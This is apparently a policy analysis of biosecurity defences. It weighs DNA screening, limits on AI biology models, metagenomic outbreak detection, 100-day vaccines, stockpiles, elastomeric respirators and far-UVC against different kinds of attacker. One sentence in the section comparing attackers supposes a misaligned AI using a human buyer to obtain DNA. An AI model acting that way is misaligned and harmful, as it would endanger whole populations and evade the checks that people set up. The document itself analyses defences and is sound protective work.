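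Specialised biology models are especially hard to control. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. According to CSIS, only a handful of biological design tools have any safeguards. One is Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the living world, whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Another team later restored part of the missing ability, with modest results.

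Leaving data out of one model achieves little if anyone can still use the same data. Tiered access tries to address this by keeping most biological data open and giving the small part most useful for making a virus more dangerous only to researchers whose identity and purpose have been checked. Hospitals already share patient records in a similar way. Tiered access would be most useful for new data, since copies of published data cannot be recalled. It would not stop a state with good laboratories from producing its own data.

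Bills in Congress titled the Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10568 and S. 5522) would have the federal cybersecurity agency protect genetic data systems, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). That may keep hackers out, but it would not determine which researchers should have access.

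The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, proposes that government-licensed auditors enforce safeguards against the biological misuse of AI models. Auditors could check a company's own service much more easily than copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### What experts expect from these safeguards

No experiment can measure how many epidemics screening prevents, so the best available estimates come from a 2025 survey, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The survey asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. They then estimated the likelihood again for scenarios with various AI advances and safeguards.

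| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

On the median estimates, safeguards cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. The 1.5% figure belongs to a different scenario, so it should not be compared with the 0.4%. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, a fall of 0.85 percentage points saves at least 850 lives a year on average.

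Screening accounts for only part of that benefit. The 0.4% figure applies only if the major economies require companies to screen both customers and orders, the leading AI models are closed, and their developers have protected them against attempts to get round their safeguards. No country can arrange all this alone, and the new American policy does not even cover all American buyers. If screening accounted for a tenth of the benefit, it would save at least 85 lives a year in that scenario. Its share could be much larger, or very small if most of the benefit came from the closed models.

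The experts were also wrong about timing. Most thought that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers would put today's risk near 1.5%. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of the novice laboratory trial. They also thought that the chance of an outbreak would only double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory success.

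### Value against each attacker

These ratings are judgements about how much each measure would reduce an attacker's chances if it worked as intended.

| Source of the outbreak | DNA screening | Limits on AI models and data |
|---|---|---|
| Lone misuser who must buy DNA | High | Moderate for closed models, low for open ones |
| Lone misuser with a laboratory job | Low to partial | Low to moderate |
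| Organised group | Partial | Low to partial |
| State with its own facilities | Small | Small |
| Nature | Close to nil | Close to nil |

Screening is most effective against people who have to buy materials from strangers and have no institution to vouch for them. How many lives it saves also depends on how likely the attempts it stops were to succeed. Suppose screening stops 72% of attempts. It would prevent 3.6 successful attacks per hundred attempts by novices with a 5% chance of success, and about 43 per hundred by trained biologists with a 60% chance. Screening is therefore most valuable when it stops someone with training who still has to order DNA. Laboratory insiders may not need to order anything, and Chan and colleagues warn that they can also bypass checks on identity and authorisation.

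An organised group can pool its skills, and it may include someone with genuine credentials, who could make a customer check less reliable. But a group also tends to buy more and involve more people, which leaves more evidence for investigators. A misaligned AI that relied on a human buyer would face the same checks as that buyer.

A state can make its own DNA, keep its own pathogen collection and direct its own suppliers. Screening might inconvenience a less advanced state that imports what it needs, but it would do little against a programme like the Soviet one. Limits on AI models have the same weakness, because a capable state can build or modify a model.

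Natural outbreaks don't start with someone ordering DNA, so screening does almost nothing to prevent them. To meet the no-regret test, it must therefore prevent enough harm from deliberate attacks to justify its full expense and the delays it causes to legitimate research. That may be easy if the scheme is cheap and attacks are likely, but the case for screening then depends on what one believes about the threat. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or man-made.

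### Signs that a screening scheme is failing

A scheme can look more effective than it is when suppliers only declare that they comply. NIST is supposed to replace these declarations with red-team tests, in which testers pose as attackers. But its duties depend on funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王, doubts that the money is certain. The policy came 15 months after its deadline. If most suppliers are still untested in October 2027, a budget holder should assume that protection is well below the target.

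A lack of test results is also a bad sign, but publishing every supplier's results would show attackers which companies to use. A sensible compromise is to publish the overall pass rate and give the names of failing suppliers only to officials. The tests have to change as AI improves, or a high pass rate will show only that suppliers can pass an outdated test.

Rising false alarms deserve attention even when the software catches every test order. An official can ask how many orders each reviewer handles, how long customers wait, and whether buyers are moving to companies that do not screen. The official can also ask what happens after a supplier reports a suspicious order. If the police or the FBI rarely follow up, a refused customer can try another supplier.

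## Assessing outbreak detection, vaccines and drugs

DNA screening is meant to prevent attacks, and it does almost nothing about natural disease. Outbreak detection, vaccines and drugs can't keep a pathogen out of an attacker's hands, but they can save lives in an outbreak from any source. They also depend on each other, because detection alone doesn't cure anyone and vaccines do little for people who have already caught the disease. An official should therefore assess them together and ask how many days each purchase would save between the first infection and the last vaccination.

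### How much a day is worth

Suppose infections double every three days in a city of a million people. If the health department detects the outbreak when 1 person in 10,000 is infected, it has 100 cases to deal with. If it detects the outbreak at 1 in 100, it has 10,000. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 100), so detecting the outbreak at the lower level gives the department about 20 more days. Contact tracers might reach everyone who met 100 infected people, but they couldn't do this for 10,000.

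Twenty days is still far too short to produce a new vaccine. If nothing slowed the disease, it would spread from 1 in 10,000 people to the whole city in 13.3 doublings, or about 40 days. Real outbreaks slow down as fewer people remain to infect, but not by enough to change the conclusion. A vaccine that took 100 days would arrive too late in either case.

The early alarm becomes much more valuable if the city can also slow the spread. If masks, cleaner air and fewer gatherings stretch the doubling time from three days to 15, infections grow about a hundredfold in 100 days. With the early alarm, about 1 person in 100 has caught the disease when the vaccine arrives, so nearly everyone can still benefit, whereas with the late alarm most of the city has already been infected. A budget that covers detection and vaccines but not measures to slow the spread in between could lose most of the value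 of both.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to anthrax, which hardly ever passes from person to person. Speed still matters because antibiotics work much better if people take them before they fall ill.

### Three ways to raise an alarm

The oldest way to detect an outbreak is clinical reporting. A patient sees a doctor, who orders tests for the usual infections. If they come back negative, the doctor may send a sample to a specialist laboratory, which may find something new. Somebody then has to notice that other doctors have similar patients. Clinical reporting shows at once that people are being harmed, and it works well for a disease with severe or strange symptoms, but badly when the illness looks like a cold or the patients are scattered across many hospitals.

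Clinical reporting is weakest against a disease with a long silent phase, in which people are infectious but feel well. If infections double every three days and symptoms take 15 days to appear, the people who are ill today caught the disease five doublings ago. For each of them, about 31 others are infected and don't know it. HIV, which spreads more slowly but stays silent for years, had infected many people before doctors first described AIDS in 1981.

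Targeted wastewater testing can detect a virus even if no one feels ill. Infected people shed genetic material into the sewers, a treatment plant collects a sample, and a laboratory measures a particular virus in it. The laboratory can use PCR, a method that copies chosen stretches of genetic material, but other methods also work. In 2013 Israel used an older one to find poliovirus in sewage, and vaccinated children before any were paralysed. This response worked because officials were already looking for polio and already had the vaccine.

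Nauta, McManus and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance*, simulated sewage testing for the COVID-19 virus and found that the measured concentration varies even when the number of infected people stays the same. A single high reading may therefore be very weak evidence that infections have risen.

The larger limitation is that a targeted test can find only what its designers chose to look for. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tests volunteers' nasal swabs and aircraft wastewater at airports. Friedman, Morfino and Ernst report that the programme identified two Omicron subvariants of the COVID-19 virus six weeks before anyone reported them globally. But according to CBS News, when the CDC was monitoring outbreaks of Marburg virus, Ebola and mpox abroad, it could test aircraft wastewater only for mpox.

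Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, aircraft toilet waste or a nasal swab, so nobody has to choose in advance which pathogens to test for. Software compares the fragments with databases of known organisms, and can also look for signs of genetic engineering or for a sequence that becomes more common every week. People then review whatever the software flags. If a result is surprising, *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends taking another sample and confirming it with a different method, such as PCR.

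When a laboratory looks for everything in a sample, most of what it sequences is irrelevant. Sewage is full of bacteria and plant viruses, and material from a virus that infects the lungs may be extremely rare in it. Sequencing alone also can't show whether an unfamiliar virus makes anyone ill.

In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues at RAND (2026) simulated three detection systems in a deployed military population. All three used metagenomic sequencing, but one began when people reported symptoms, another began when wearable sensors detected changes in the body, and the third sampled the environment continuously. Environmental sampling found a COVID-like virus fastest, followed by the wearables. Their advantage over symptom reports shrank when the disease spread very fast or when few infections were asymptomatic. The case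 for continuous sequencing therefore depends heavily on diseases that spread without symptoms, and an official who thinks these unlikely could reasonably spend more on doctors and ordinary laboratories.

### What the Nucleic Acid Observatory has found

Much of the public evidence on metagenomic early warning comes from SecureBio Detection, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes how its researchers studied the amount of sequencing needed to find a virus. They combined sewage data with estimates of how many people were infected at the time, then calculated what share of the genetic fragments would come from a virus if it had infected 1% of the population that week.

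For the COVID-19 virus, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated between 0.38 and 240 fragments per billion, depending on which earlier study's samples they used. Differences between sewer systems and laboratory methods probably explain much of the variation.

These figures allow a rough check on the 1 in 10,000 alarm. If that share of people catches a COVID-like virus in a week, the expected number of fragments from the virus falls a hundredfold, to between 0.004 and 2.4 per billion fragments read. The network that supplies the Observatory's sewage data typically reads about a billion fragments per sample, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. In the best case, a sample would contain two or three fragments of the virus. In the worst case, a laboratory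 would need about 260 samples to expect one.

SecureBio now plans to read 80 billion fragments a week. If the virus were equally common everywhere the network samples, that would yield about 190 viral fragments in the best case and 0.3 in the worst. Grimm and colleagues considered alarm thresholds from 10 to 1,000 fragments, so the planned system might catch this outbreak easily or miss it completely. A government should measure sensitivity in its own sewers before it signs a national contract.

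Laboratories can improve their chances of detecting chosen viruses by enriching a sample for them before sequencing it. Grimm and colleagues estimated that a panel for about 40 respiratory viruses would cut the yearly cost of detecting a COVID-like virus by a factor of 24 to 29, if the aim was to find it before 0.01% of people had been infected. But enrichment may make it harder to find viruses that are not on the panel, and finding those is the main reason to pay for metagenomics.

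Results from the working system are encouraging. In its March update, SecureBio (2026) reported that its network had detected a single measles case in a sewer area with more than a million people, and had found measles 21 times by then. Another team, Lungfish (2026), found measles in wastewater in two US states before anyone had reported a case to health authorities. These successes don't show how sensitive the systems usually are. SecureBio concedes that to work this out, it would need to know how many measles cases its network missed.

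Slowness is a bigger weakness. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three. The table shows what this would mean for a sample taken when 1 person in 10,000 is infected, again assuming that infections double every three days.

| Time from sample to result | People infected when the result arrives |
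|---|---|
| 14 days (the starting point for the grant) | 1 in 390 |
| 7 days (the network's best time by March 2026) | 1 in 2,000 |
| 3 days (the target) | 1 in 5,000 |

Saving eleven days would leave the health department with about a thirteenth as many infections. To get the same benefit from sensitivity alone, the laboratory would have to detect a virus 13 times rarer. SecureBio expects most of the gain to come from better transport, automation and data handling, which sounds more achievable than a scientific breakthrough but has yet to happen. Some automation already works, with AI models now handling the clear-cut flags and cutting the human reviewers' workload by about 80%.

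Testing nasal swabs and aircraft wastewater may be a cheaper way to detect outbreaks. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, explains that detection can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the signal than on whom a programme samples. Human viruses made up a much larger share of the aircraft samples than of city sewage. The Observatory's staff also collect swabs from passers-by in Boston and pool them before sequencing. They had collected more than 16,000 by March 2026.

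Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes a US system costing up to $100 million a year. The CDC would receive $80 million of that for three streams of samples.

| Samples | Yearly cost | Expected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers' nasal swabs at 20 airports | $44 million | Finds a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015% of air travellers are infected |
| Aircraft wastewater at six airports | $10 million | Finds a different set of pathogens before 0.04% of travellers are infected |
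| Patients' respiratory samples that tested negative for known viruses | $26 million | No figure; best for diseases that make people ill quickly |

For a pathogen that both airport streams could find, the gap between 0.04% and 0.015% is about 1.4 doublings, or four days at the rate used above. The swabs would cost an extra $34 million a year to gain those four days. That may be worth the money, especially as the swabs also find pathogens that the wastewater would miss, but officials should see the extra cost set against the days gained.

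Grimm worked at the Observatory, and his sensitivity figures come from simulations. The figures also apply to air travellers, who may catch a new disease well before or well after the rest of the country. A pilot at a few airports would test the figures for much less money, and Demarsh and colleagues recommend a limited deployment for the same reason.

### From a genetic sequence to a vaccination

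Once laboratories have a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design a vaccine quickly. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. The American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

Testing took most of the remaining time. Small trials checked safety and dose. From July, trials with tens of thousands of people compared the vaccine with a dummy injection, until enough volunteers had fallen ill to reveal a difference. Britain authorised the first of these vaccines on 2 December, 326 days after the genome came out. Manufacturers had shortened the wait by starting production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Filling vials, shipping them and giving the injections took more time, and many people in poor countries waited another year or more.

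The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 group of rich democracies backed in 2021, aims to cut the 326 days to 100. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which finances vaccine research, leads the work on vaccines, and the mission also covers tests and treatments. The 100 days start when scientists recognise a pandemic threat and end when a vaccine is ready for a first authorisation and for production at scale. This excludes the weeks before scientists recognise the threat and the months it takes to vaccinate a population.

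Most of the time saved has to come from work done before the outbreak. Researchers can develop prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses, so that they only have to adjust one when a new member of the family appears. Regulators can review the production method in advance. Hospitals can agree on trial plans and keep staff ready to run them, and governments can pay factories to stay prepared. Even then, 100 days leaves little time to wait for thousands of volunteers to be exposed to the virus. Regulators would probably have to authorise early use on weaker evidence, such as antibody levels, while larger trials continued. Faster authorisation increases the risk of missing a rare vaccine injury.

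### How many lives a 100-day vaccine would have saved

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year. *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for Vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths, mostly in lower-middle-income countries.

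That estimate assumes that governments would have kept the restrictions they actually had, but early vaccination would have tempted many to reopen sooner. If countries had lifted restrictions earlier as vaccination progressed, the number of lives saved would have fallen to about 5.8 million, but people would have spent much less time under restrictions. Adding more factories and stronger health systems to the original scenario, so that doses reached people faster, raised the number to about 11 million, nearly 3 million more than from inventing the vaccine faster alone.

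The model also assumes that a good vaccine is possible. One was possible for COVID-19, but four decades of research have not produced a licensed HIV vaccine. COVID-19 also spread slowly enough, with restrictions, for a vaccine on day 100 to have reached most people before the virus did. The benefit would be smaller if a disease spread faster or the public refused to stay at home again. The 8.3 million figure is a good reason to take speed seriously, but officials should not treat it as a forecast for an engineered pandemic.

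As of 2026, no vaccine against a newly discovered pathogen has gone from sequence to authorisation in 100 days, the mission's target. In 2025 the United States cancelled a group of vaccine projects that used mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's vaccine. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues were still calling for reforms to clinical trials, the development of medicines and emergency manufacturing, so that the country could respond to an outbreak with what they call a "warm start".

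Drugs are sometimes quicker than vaccines, because doctors can try medicines that already exist. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first COVID-19 patient in March 2020 and within 100 days had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It got that result so quickly because hospitals across the country had joined one large, simple study.

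### Stockpiles and platforms

A stockpile holds finished medicines for particular threats, such as smallpox vaccine or antibiotics for anthrax, and health workers can start handing them out within days of an alarm. A platform is an adaptable method of making medicines. Moderna, for example, made its COVID-19 vaccine by putting a genetic sequence from the virus into a type of vaccine it had already been developing. Scientists can use a platform against diseases that nobody predicted, but only after the long wait described above.

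Whether a stockpile or a platform is the better buy depends on how well the buyer can predict the pathogen. In a hypothetical example, a stockpile would save 100,000 lives if the attacker used the one agent it treats, and none otherwise. For the same money, a platform would save 30,000 lives whatever the agent. The stockpile would save more lives on average only if the chance of the attacker using that agent were above 30%. Such a chance might be realistic for a lone person misusing AI to copy a famous weapon, since most known candidates come from a short list.

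A capable state may deliberately choose an agent that its target's stockpile does not cover. Governments buy many of their medicines through public contracts, so a hostile planner can often learn what they hold. The stockpile would still have some value because it would have removed the attacker's easiest option, but it might never save a life directly. An AI that helped attackers alter known agents would also weaken stockpiles. Vaccine platforms are less vulnerable to these tactics, provided that laboratories can get the agent's genetic sequence and that a vaccine against it is possible.

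When a contagious disease has no stockpiled treatment, the outcome may depend on how long a platform takes to produce one. It therefore makes sense to hold stocks for a few agents that are both well known and very dangerous, and to put most new money into platforms and ways to shorten that delay.

### Does biology favour the attacker?

RAND published *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* in 2025. Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster, its authors, asked whether attackers or defenders hold the advantage, and Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises their answer. They identify five differences between attackers and defenders, and four of them favour the attacker:

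- A released pathogen multiplies much faster than defenders can develop, approve and distribute a vaccine.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defending against it costs billions.
- Defenders must prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless variants, but an attacker can pick one.
- An attacker can fail many times and try again, while one failure by the defenders could be catastrophic.

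The remaining difference is that defenders have better access to money, laboratories and open science, though this advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. If the study is right, defenders could be spending money on a race they are bound to lose.

However, a budget holder can accept all of this and still find the spending worthwhile. The comparison of costs matters to someone deciding who would win an arms race. For a budget, the relevant comparison is between the cost of the defence and the harm it prevents. If $5 billion of preparation prevents $50 billion of expected harm, it is a bargain even if the attack costs only $300,000. (The attack's low price still matters because it affects how many people try.)

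The argument about 1,500 pathogens applies to stockpiles and targeted tests, which a government must buy one disease at a time. It is much weaker against sequencing that reads all the genetic material in a sample, or against clean air. Turner himself recommends investing in defences that work against many pathogens at once.

The claim about failure is also too strong. A failed attempt can get the attacker arrested, and a defence that fails to stop an outbreak can still make it much smaller. In the city of a million, an alarm at 1 in 1,000 is worse than one at 1 in 10,000, but it still comes ten days before one at 1 in 100.

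The difference in speed is the hardest of the four to answer. Even a vaccine ready in 100 days is far slower than the spread of a disease whose cases double every three days, and no plausible investment in vaccines will close that gap. So the study's best argument supports moving money towards early detection and measures that slow the spread, rather than giving up on defence.

### Value against each source of an outbreak

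These ratings are judgements about how much each link would reduce the harm if the rest of the chain worked.

| Source of the outbreak | Early detection | Stockpiled medicines | Adaptable platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | High | High for known diseases, otherwise low | High if people can slow the spread |
| Lone misuser with a known, unmodified agent | High | High if the stock matches | Moderate |
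| Organised group | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| State programme | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Moderate |

Outbreak detection, vaccines and drugs work as well against an unmodified pathogen from a laboratory as against the same pathogen from an animal. Natural outbreaks and most accidents involve unmodified pathogens. Most lone attackers would probably use them too, because modifying a pathogen successfully takes more skill than copying one. But an attack may begin with many more infections than a natural outbreak, which would make it harder to contain by tracing contacts.

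The ratings are lower for states because a state can study the defences and plan an attack that avoids them. Early detection loses less of its value than stockpiles do, because any pathogen a state releases still has to infect people, and infections usually leave genetic traces.

If the pathogen has a long silent phase, detection is by far the most valuable of these defences. Without it, the 100 days of vaccine work might not begin until a large part of the population had been infected. Metagenomic sequencing is worth its cost in this case, and none of the other methods here could replace it.

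### Where the chain breaks

In 2025 a contractor sequencing American sewage found fragments of the COVID-19 virus alongside apparently synthetic material, and could not rule out something malicious. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes how a report of the finding, full of jargon and unlabelled diagrams, reached public health leaders just before a holiday weekend. They needed several days and urgent expert help to establish that the material was a laboratory contaminant. If the threat had been real and infections had doubled every three days, a four-day delay would have multiplied them by 2.5.

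Older systems had similar trouble. BioWatch, a US programme that samples the air for biological weapons, lost the trust of state and local officials because of false alarms, and it lacked clear rules for responding to them. In 2024 several places found H5 bird flu in their sewage and began expensive investigations. The virus had come from milk processing and farm vehicles, not infected people.

The authors are promoting their own framework for such decisions, so they have a reason to stress the problem. But their remedy is cheap compared with a national sequencing network. They want each level of concern to have actions agreed in advance and a named person with the authority to order them. They point to PulseNet, a US network that tracks food poisoning. It introduced genome sequencing together with shared methods and trained local staff, and by their account it prevents about 270,000 illnesses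 and saves $500 million a year.

An official can test a detection system by asking who would receive an alarm on a Saturday night and what that person could order before Monday. If they could only call a meeting, more sequencing will help little. Waiting for funding can also delay a response. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund that would release emergency money automatically when an outbreak met set conditions, so that health departments did not have to wait for a vote.

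Stockpile failures are harder to notice, because medicines expire while the inventory still lists them. The total number of doses is therefore misleading. An official should ask how many doses will still be usable in two years, whether the budget includes replacements, and how long it would take to deliver and administer the doses. A stockpile with no money for replacements should be counted as a defence only until its medicines expire.

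A lack of trial capacity is the easiest fault to overlook, since it has no visible effect until an outbreak begins. In 2020 many hospitals ran their own small COVID-19 trials, many of which enrolled too few patients to give an answer. The RECOVERY trial succeeded because it tested the same few treatments in patients across the UK. A government that wants medicines in 100 days should be able to say which hospitals would enrol the first patients, who has already approved the trial plan, and when the staff last practised it.

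## Assessing respirators, clean air and other physical barriers

Even if scientists meet the target of developing a vaccine within 100 days, people will have to avoid infection for more than three months without one. Physical barriers are the main way to do that while keeping essential work going. They include respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air the wearer breathes), ventilation, air filters and germicidal light. People can use them before anyone has identified the pathogen.

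### The four pillars plan

Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In October 2025 he set out a strategy with four pillars, which he described to 80,000 Hours as "basically a plan to buy time". The first is protective equipment, mainly respirators. The second is "biohardening", which means keeping pathogens out of the buildings where people eat and sleep. The third is detection, and the fourth is medical countermeasures. The first three should keep power stations, waterworks and hospitals running until the medicines arrive.

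Snyder-Beattie wants defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, because an attacker can choose or alter one to defeat stockpiled medicines. He notes that Soviet scientists created plague that resisted 16 kinds of antibiotic. Physical barriers can still block such a pathogen, because every pathogen has to enter a body and none can pass through a wall.

He illustrates the point with a thought experiment. If one person sits in a box, and an attacker and a defender can each release something into it, the attacker probably wins. If ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker infects the first, the defender can build a wall and save most of the others. This is a good argument that protection is physically possible, but it doesn't show that people would get the equipment in time or use it properly, which is where most of the plan's problems arise.

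The plan relies on elastomeric respirators, which have a reusable rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters. Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that manufacturers could make one for $10, and he thinks the first three pillars could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* makes a similar proposal with less optimistic figures.

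| | Snyder-Beattie | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one respirator | $10 (a target) | $20 to $40 |
| Storage life | 20 years | 10 years for the facepiece, 5 for the filters |
| Essential workers in the US | 30 million | 50 million |
| Cost of buying one each | $300 million | $1 billion to $2 billion |
| Average cost per year | $15 million | About $150 million |

Officials should budget using the figures in the second column until somebody sells a $10 respirator with 20 years of test data behind it. Even at those prices, the respirators are cheap compared with disposable masks. The American national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, the standard disposable respirator, in 2022, which would have lasted 50 million workers less than 11 days at one a day.

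### What respirators do in the laboratory and in hospitals

How well a respirator protects its wearer depends on its filter and its seal. An N95 filter stops at least 95% of particles, and the best elastomeric filters stop 99.97%, but air that leaks in around the edge bypasses the filter. A fit test therefore compares the concentration of particles outside the mask with that inside. In *Evaluating N95 respirator designs*, a wearer needed a ratio of at least 100 to pass, meaning the concentration inside could be no more than 1% of that outside.

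Some elastomeric respirators also filter the air the wearer breathes out. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear such a model, each with a protection factor of 100, the healthy person inhales about one ten-thousandth as much virus as they would if neither wore a mask. Snyder-Beattie believes this would stop even measles. The calculation applies only while both masks fit and both people keep them on.

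Trials in real workplaces have found much smaller effects. A 2023 review by Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, covered 13 randomised trials of surgical masks and five that compared respirators with surgical masks, according to *Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness*, an article by sceptics. In the pooled results, respirator wearers had an 18% lower risk of influenza-like illness than surgical mask wearers, according to *Effectiveness of N95 Mask Fit Testing*. The plausible range ran from a 34% reduction to a 3% increase, so the trials could not rule out no effect.

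Part of the explanation may be how long people wore them. *Masking for COVID-19 and other respiratory viral infections* reports that N95s did better than surgical masks in two Chinese trials in which hospital staff wore them continuously, but not in two North American trials in which staff wore them only for certain tasks. No published trial had compared N95s with no mask. Most mask trials also counted infections only among wearers, so, as *Protocol* points out, they missed any protection for other people.

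*Minimising the duration of N95 respirator use during hospital SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks* compared 18 hospital outbreaks and found about 72% fewer new infections where everyone switched to N95s. But all eight outbreaks with N95s began in August 2022 or later, while the earliest of the ten with surgical masks began in January 2021. Changes in the virus and in people's immunity could account for some of the difference.

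There is even less evidence on elastomeric respirators. Barros, Sifri and colleagues noted in *Effectiveness of Elastomeric Half-Mask Respirators vs N95 Filtering Facepiece Respirators* (2021) that the signs of better protection came from simulations and industrial workplaces. People in a deadly pandemic would probably wear respirators more carefully than nurses in an ordinary flu season, so planners can reasonably hope for more than 18%, but no trial supports planning on 99%.

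### How ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light clean a room

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, while a filter unit cleans the indoor air and returns it. Engineers measure both in air changes per hour. If the air mixes well and an infected person sheds virus at a steady rate, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to the total air changes per hour. If an office has two air changes an hour and the owner adds a filter unit worth four more, the total triples and the amount of virus falls to a third. In a room that already had 36 air changes an hour, the same unit would reduce the amount of virus by only a tenth.

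Ventilation and filters give less protection to people talking face to face, who breathe in each other's air before it can be cleaned. Fans also make noise and use energy, which limits how much air a building can clean with these methods alone.

Ultraviolet light destroys the ability of airborne particles to infect but leaves them in the air. Conventional germicidal lamps, at a wavelength of 254 nanometres (nm), can cause skin cancer and cataracts, so installers aim them at the space above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nm. Welch, Buonanno and colleagues (2018), in *Far-UVC light*, explain that the outer layers of the skin and eye absorb far-UVC before it reaches living cells. Bacteria and viruses are small enough for it to penetrate.

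Snyder-Beattie leaves far-UVC out of his two-year plan because he doubts anyone could install enough lamps in time. For an emergency, he is more interested in glycol vapours, which theatres use in fog machines. Experiments in military barracks in the 1940s suggested the vapours could reduce airborne pathogens 10,000-fold. He considers that close to a best case and expects about a 30-fold reduction in a real building, where fresh air keeps carrying the vapour away. He also wants more research on the effects of breathing it for long periods.

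### The 2024 test in an occupied room

Scientists can't ethically fill an office with a human virus to test whether a lamp destroys it. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) describes a test using mouse norovirus, which is harmless to people. The test took place at Columbia University, in a room of about 38 square metres where staff empty used bedding from mouse cages. The bedding releases large amounts of the virus.

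The team put four far-UVC fixtures in the ceiling and switched them on and off in alternate weeks for four months. While the staff worked, a sampler on a shelf collected 12 air samples with the lamps on and eight with them off. The team then tested how well the virus in each sample could infect cells, and found 99.8% less infectious virus with the lamps on (plausible range 98.2% to 99.9%).

The fall was far larger than the 66% or so that the team had expected from laboratory tests, David Brenner, one of the authors, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Far-UVC light can virtually eliminate airborne virus*. Viruses may be more vulnerable in turbulent room air than in the laboratory apparatus. The gap may also be specific to this room, where the air mixed poorly and the only sampler stood in a spot where the air may have been unusually still.

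The uncertainty is clearest when the lamps' effect is expressed in air changes. If the air had mixed perfectly, the lamps would have been equivalent to 14,800 air changes an hour. A standard correction for very poor mixing lowers that to 1,480, and an earlier experiment with bacteria in a test chamber gave 184. Even 184 would be excellent, because it would cut airborne pathogens about 93-fold in a well-mixed office with two air changes an hour. The Columbia study is therefore good evidence that far-UVC can clean the air of a room, though it did not measure whether this prevented illness.

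Safety is less settled for long exposures than for short ones. Buonanno and colleagues cite a 66-week study in which mice developed no skin cancer, but nobody has followed people under these lamps for decades. Countries also disagree about the limits. A person standing for eight hours at the brightest spot in the Columbia room would have received about 80 millijoules per square centimetre, which is half the American guideline for eyes but more than three times the daily limit that applied in a later Danish trial. The average dose in the room was much lower and would have met both limits.

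Far-UVC also produces ozone, which irritates the lungs and can react with other vapours to form fine particles. Buonanno and colleagues found no increase, but their room had 36 air changes an hour, so they would not have expected one. The lamps are most useful in poorly ventilated rooms, which is also where ozone would build up. In *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) therefore ran their tests in a small conference room with only 1.3 air changes an hour. An owner who installs lamps should measure ozone in the building's worst-ventilated room.

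### Trials in care homes

Residents of care homes spend most of their time indoors and often catch respiratory infections, so they are a good group in which to test whether cleaner air prevents illness. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* reports a randomised trial of conventional germicidal lamps in shared rooms, during which residents had 596 infections. The main comparison, made within each cycle of the trial, found no significant difference, but an analysis of the whole period found a statistically significant 12.2% reduction in infections.

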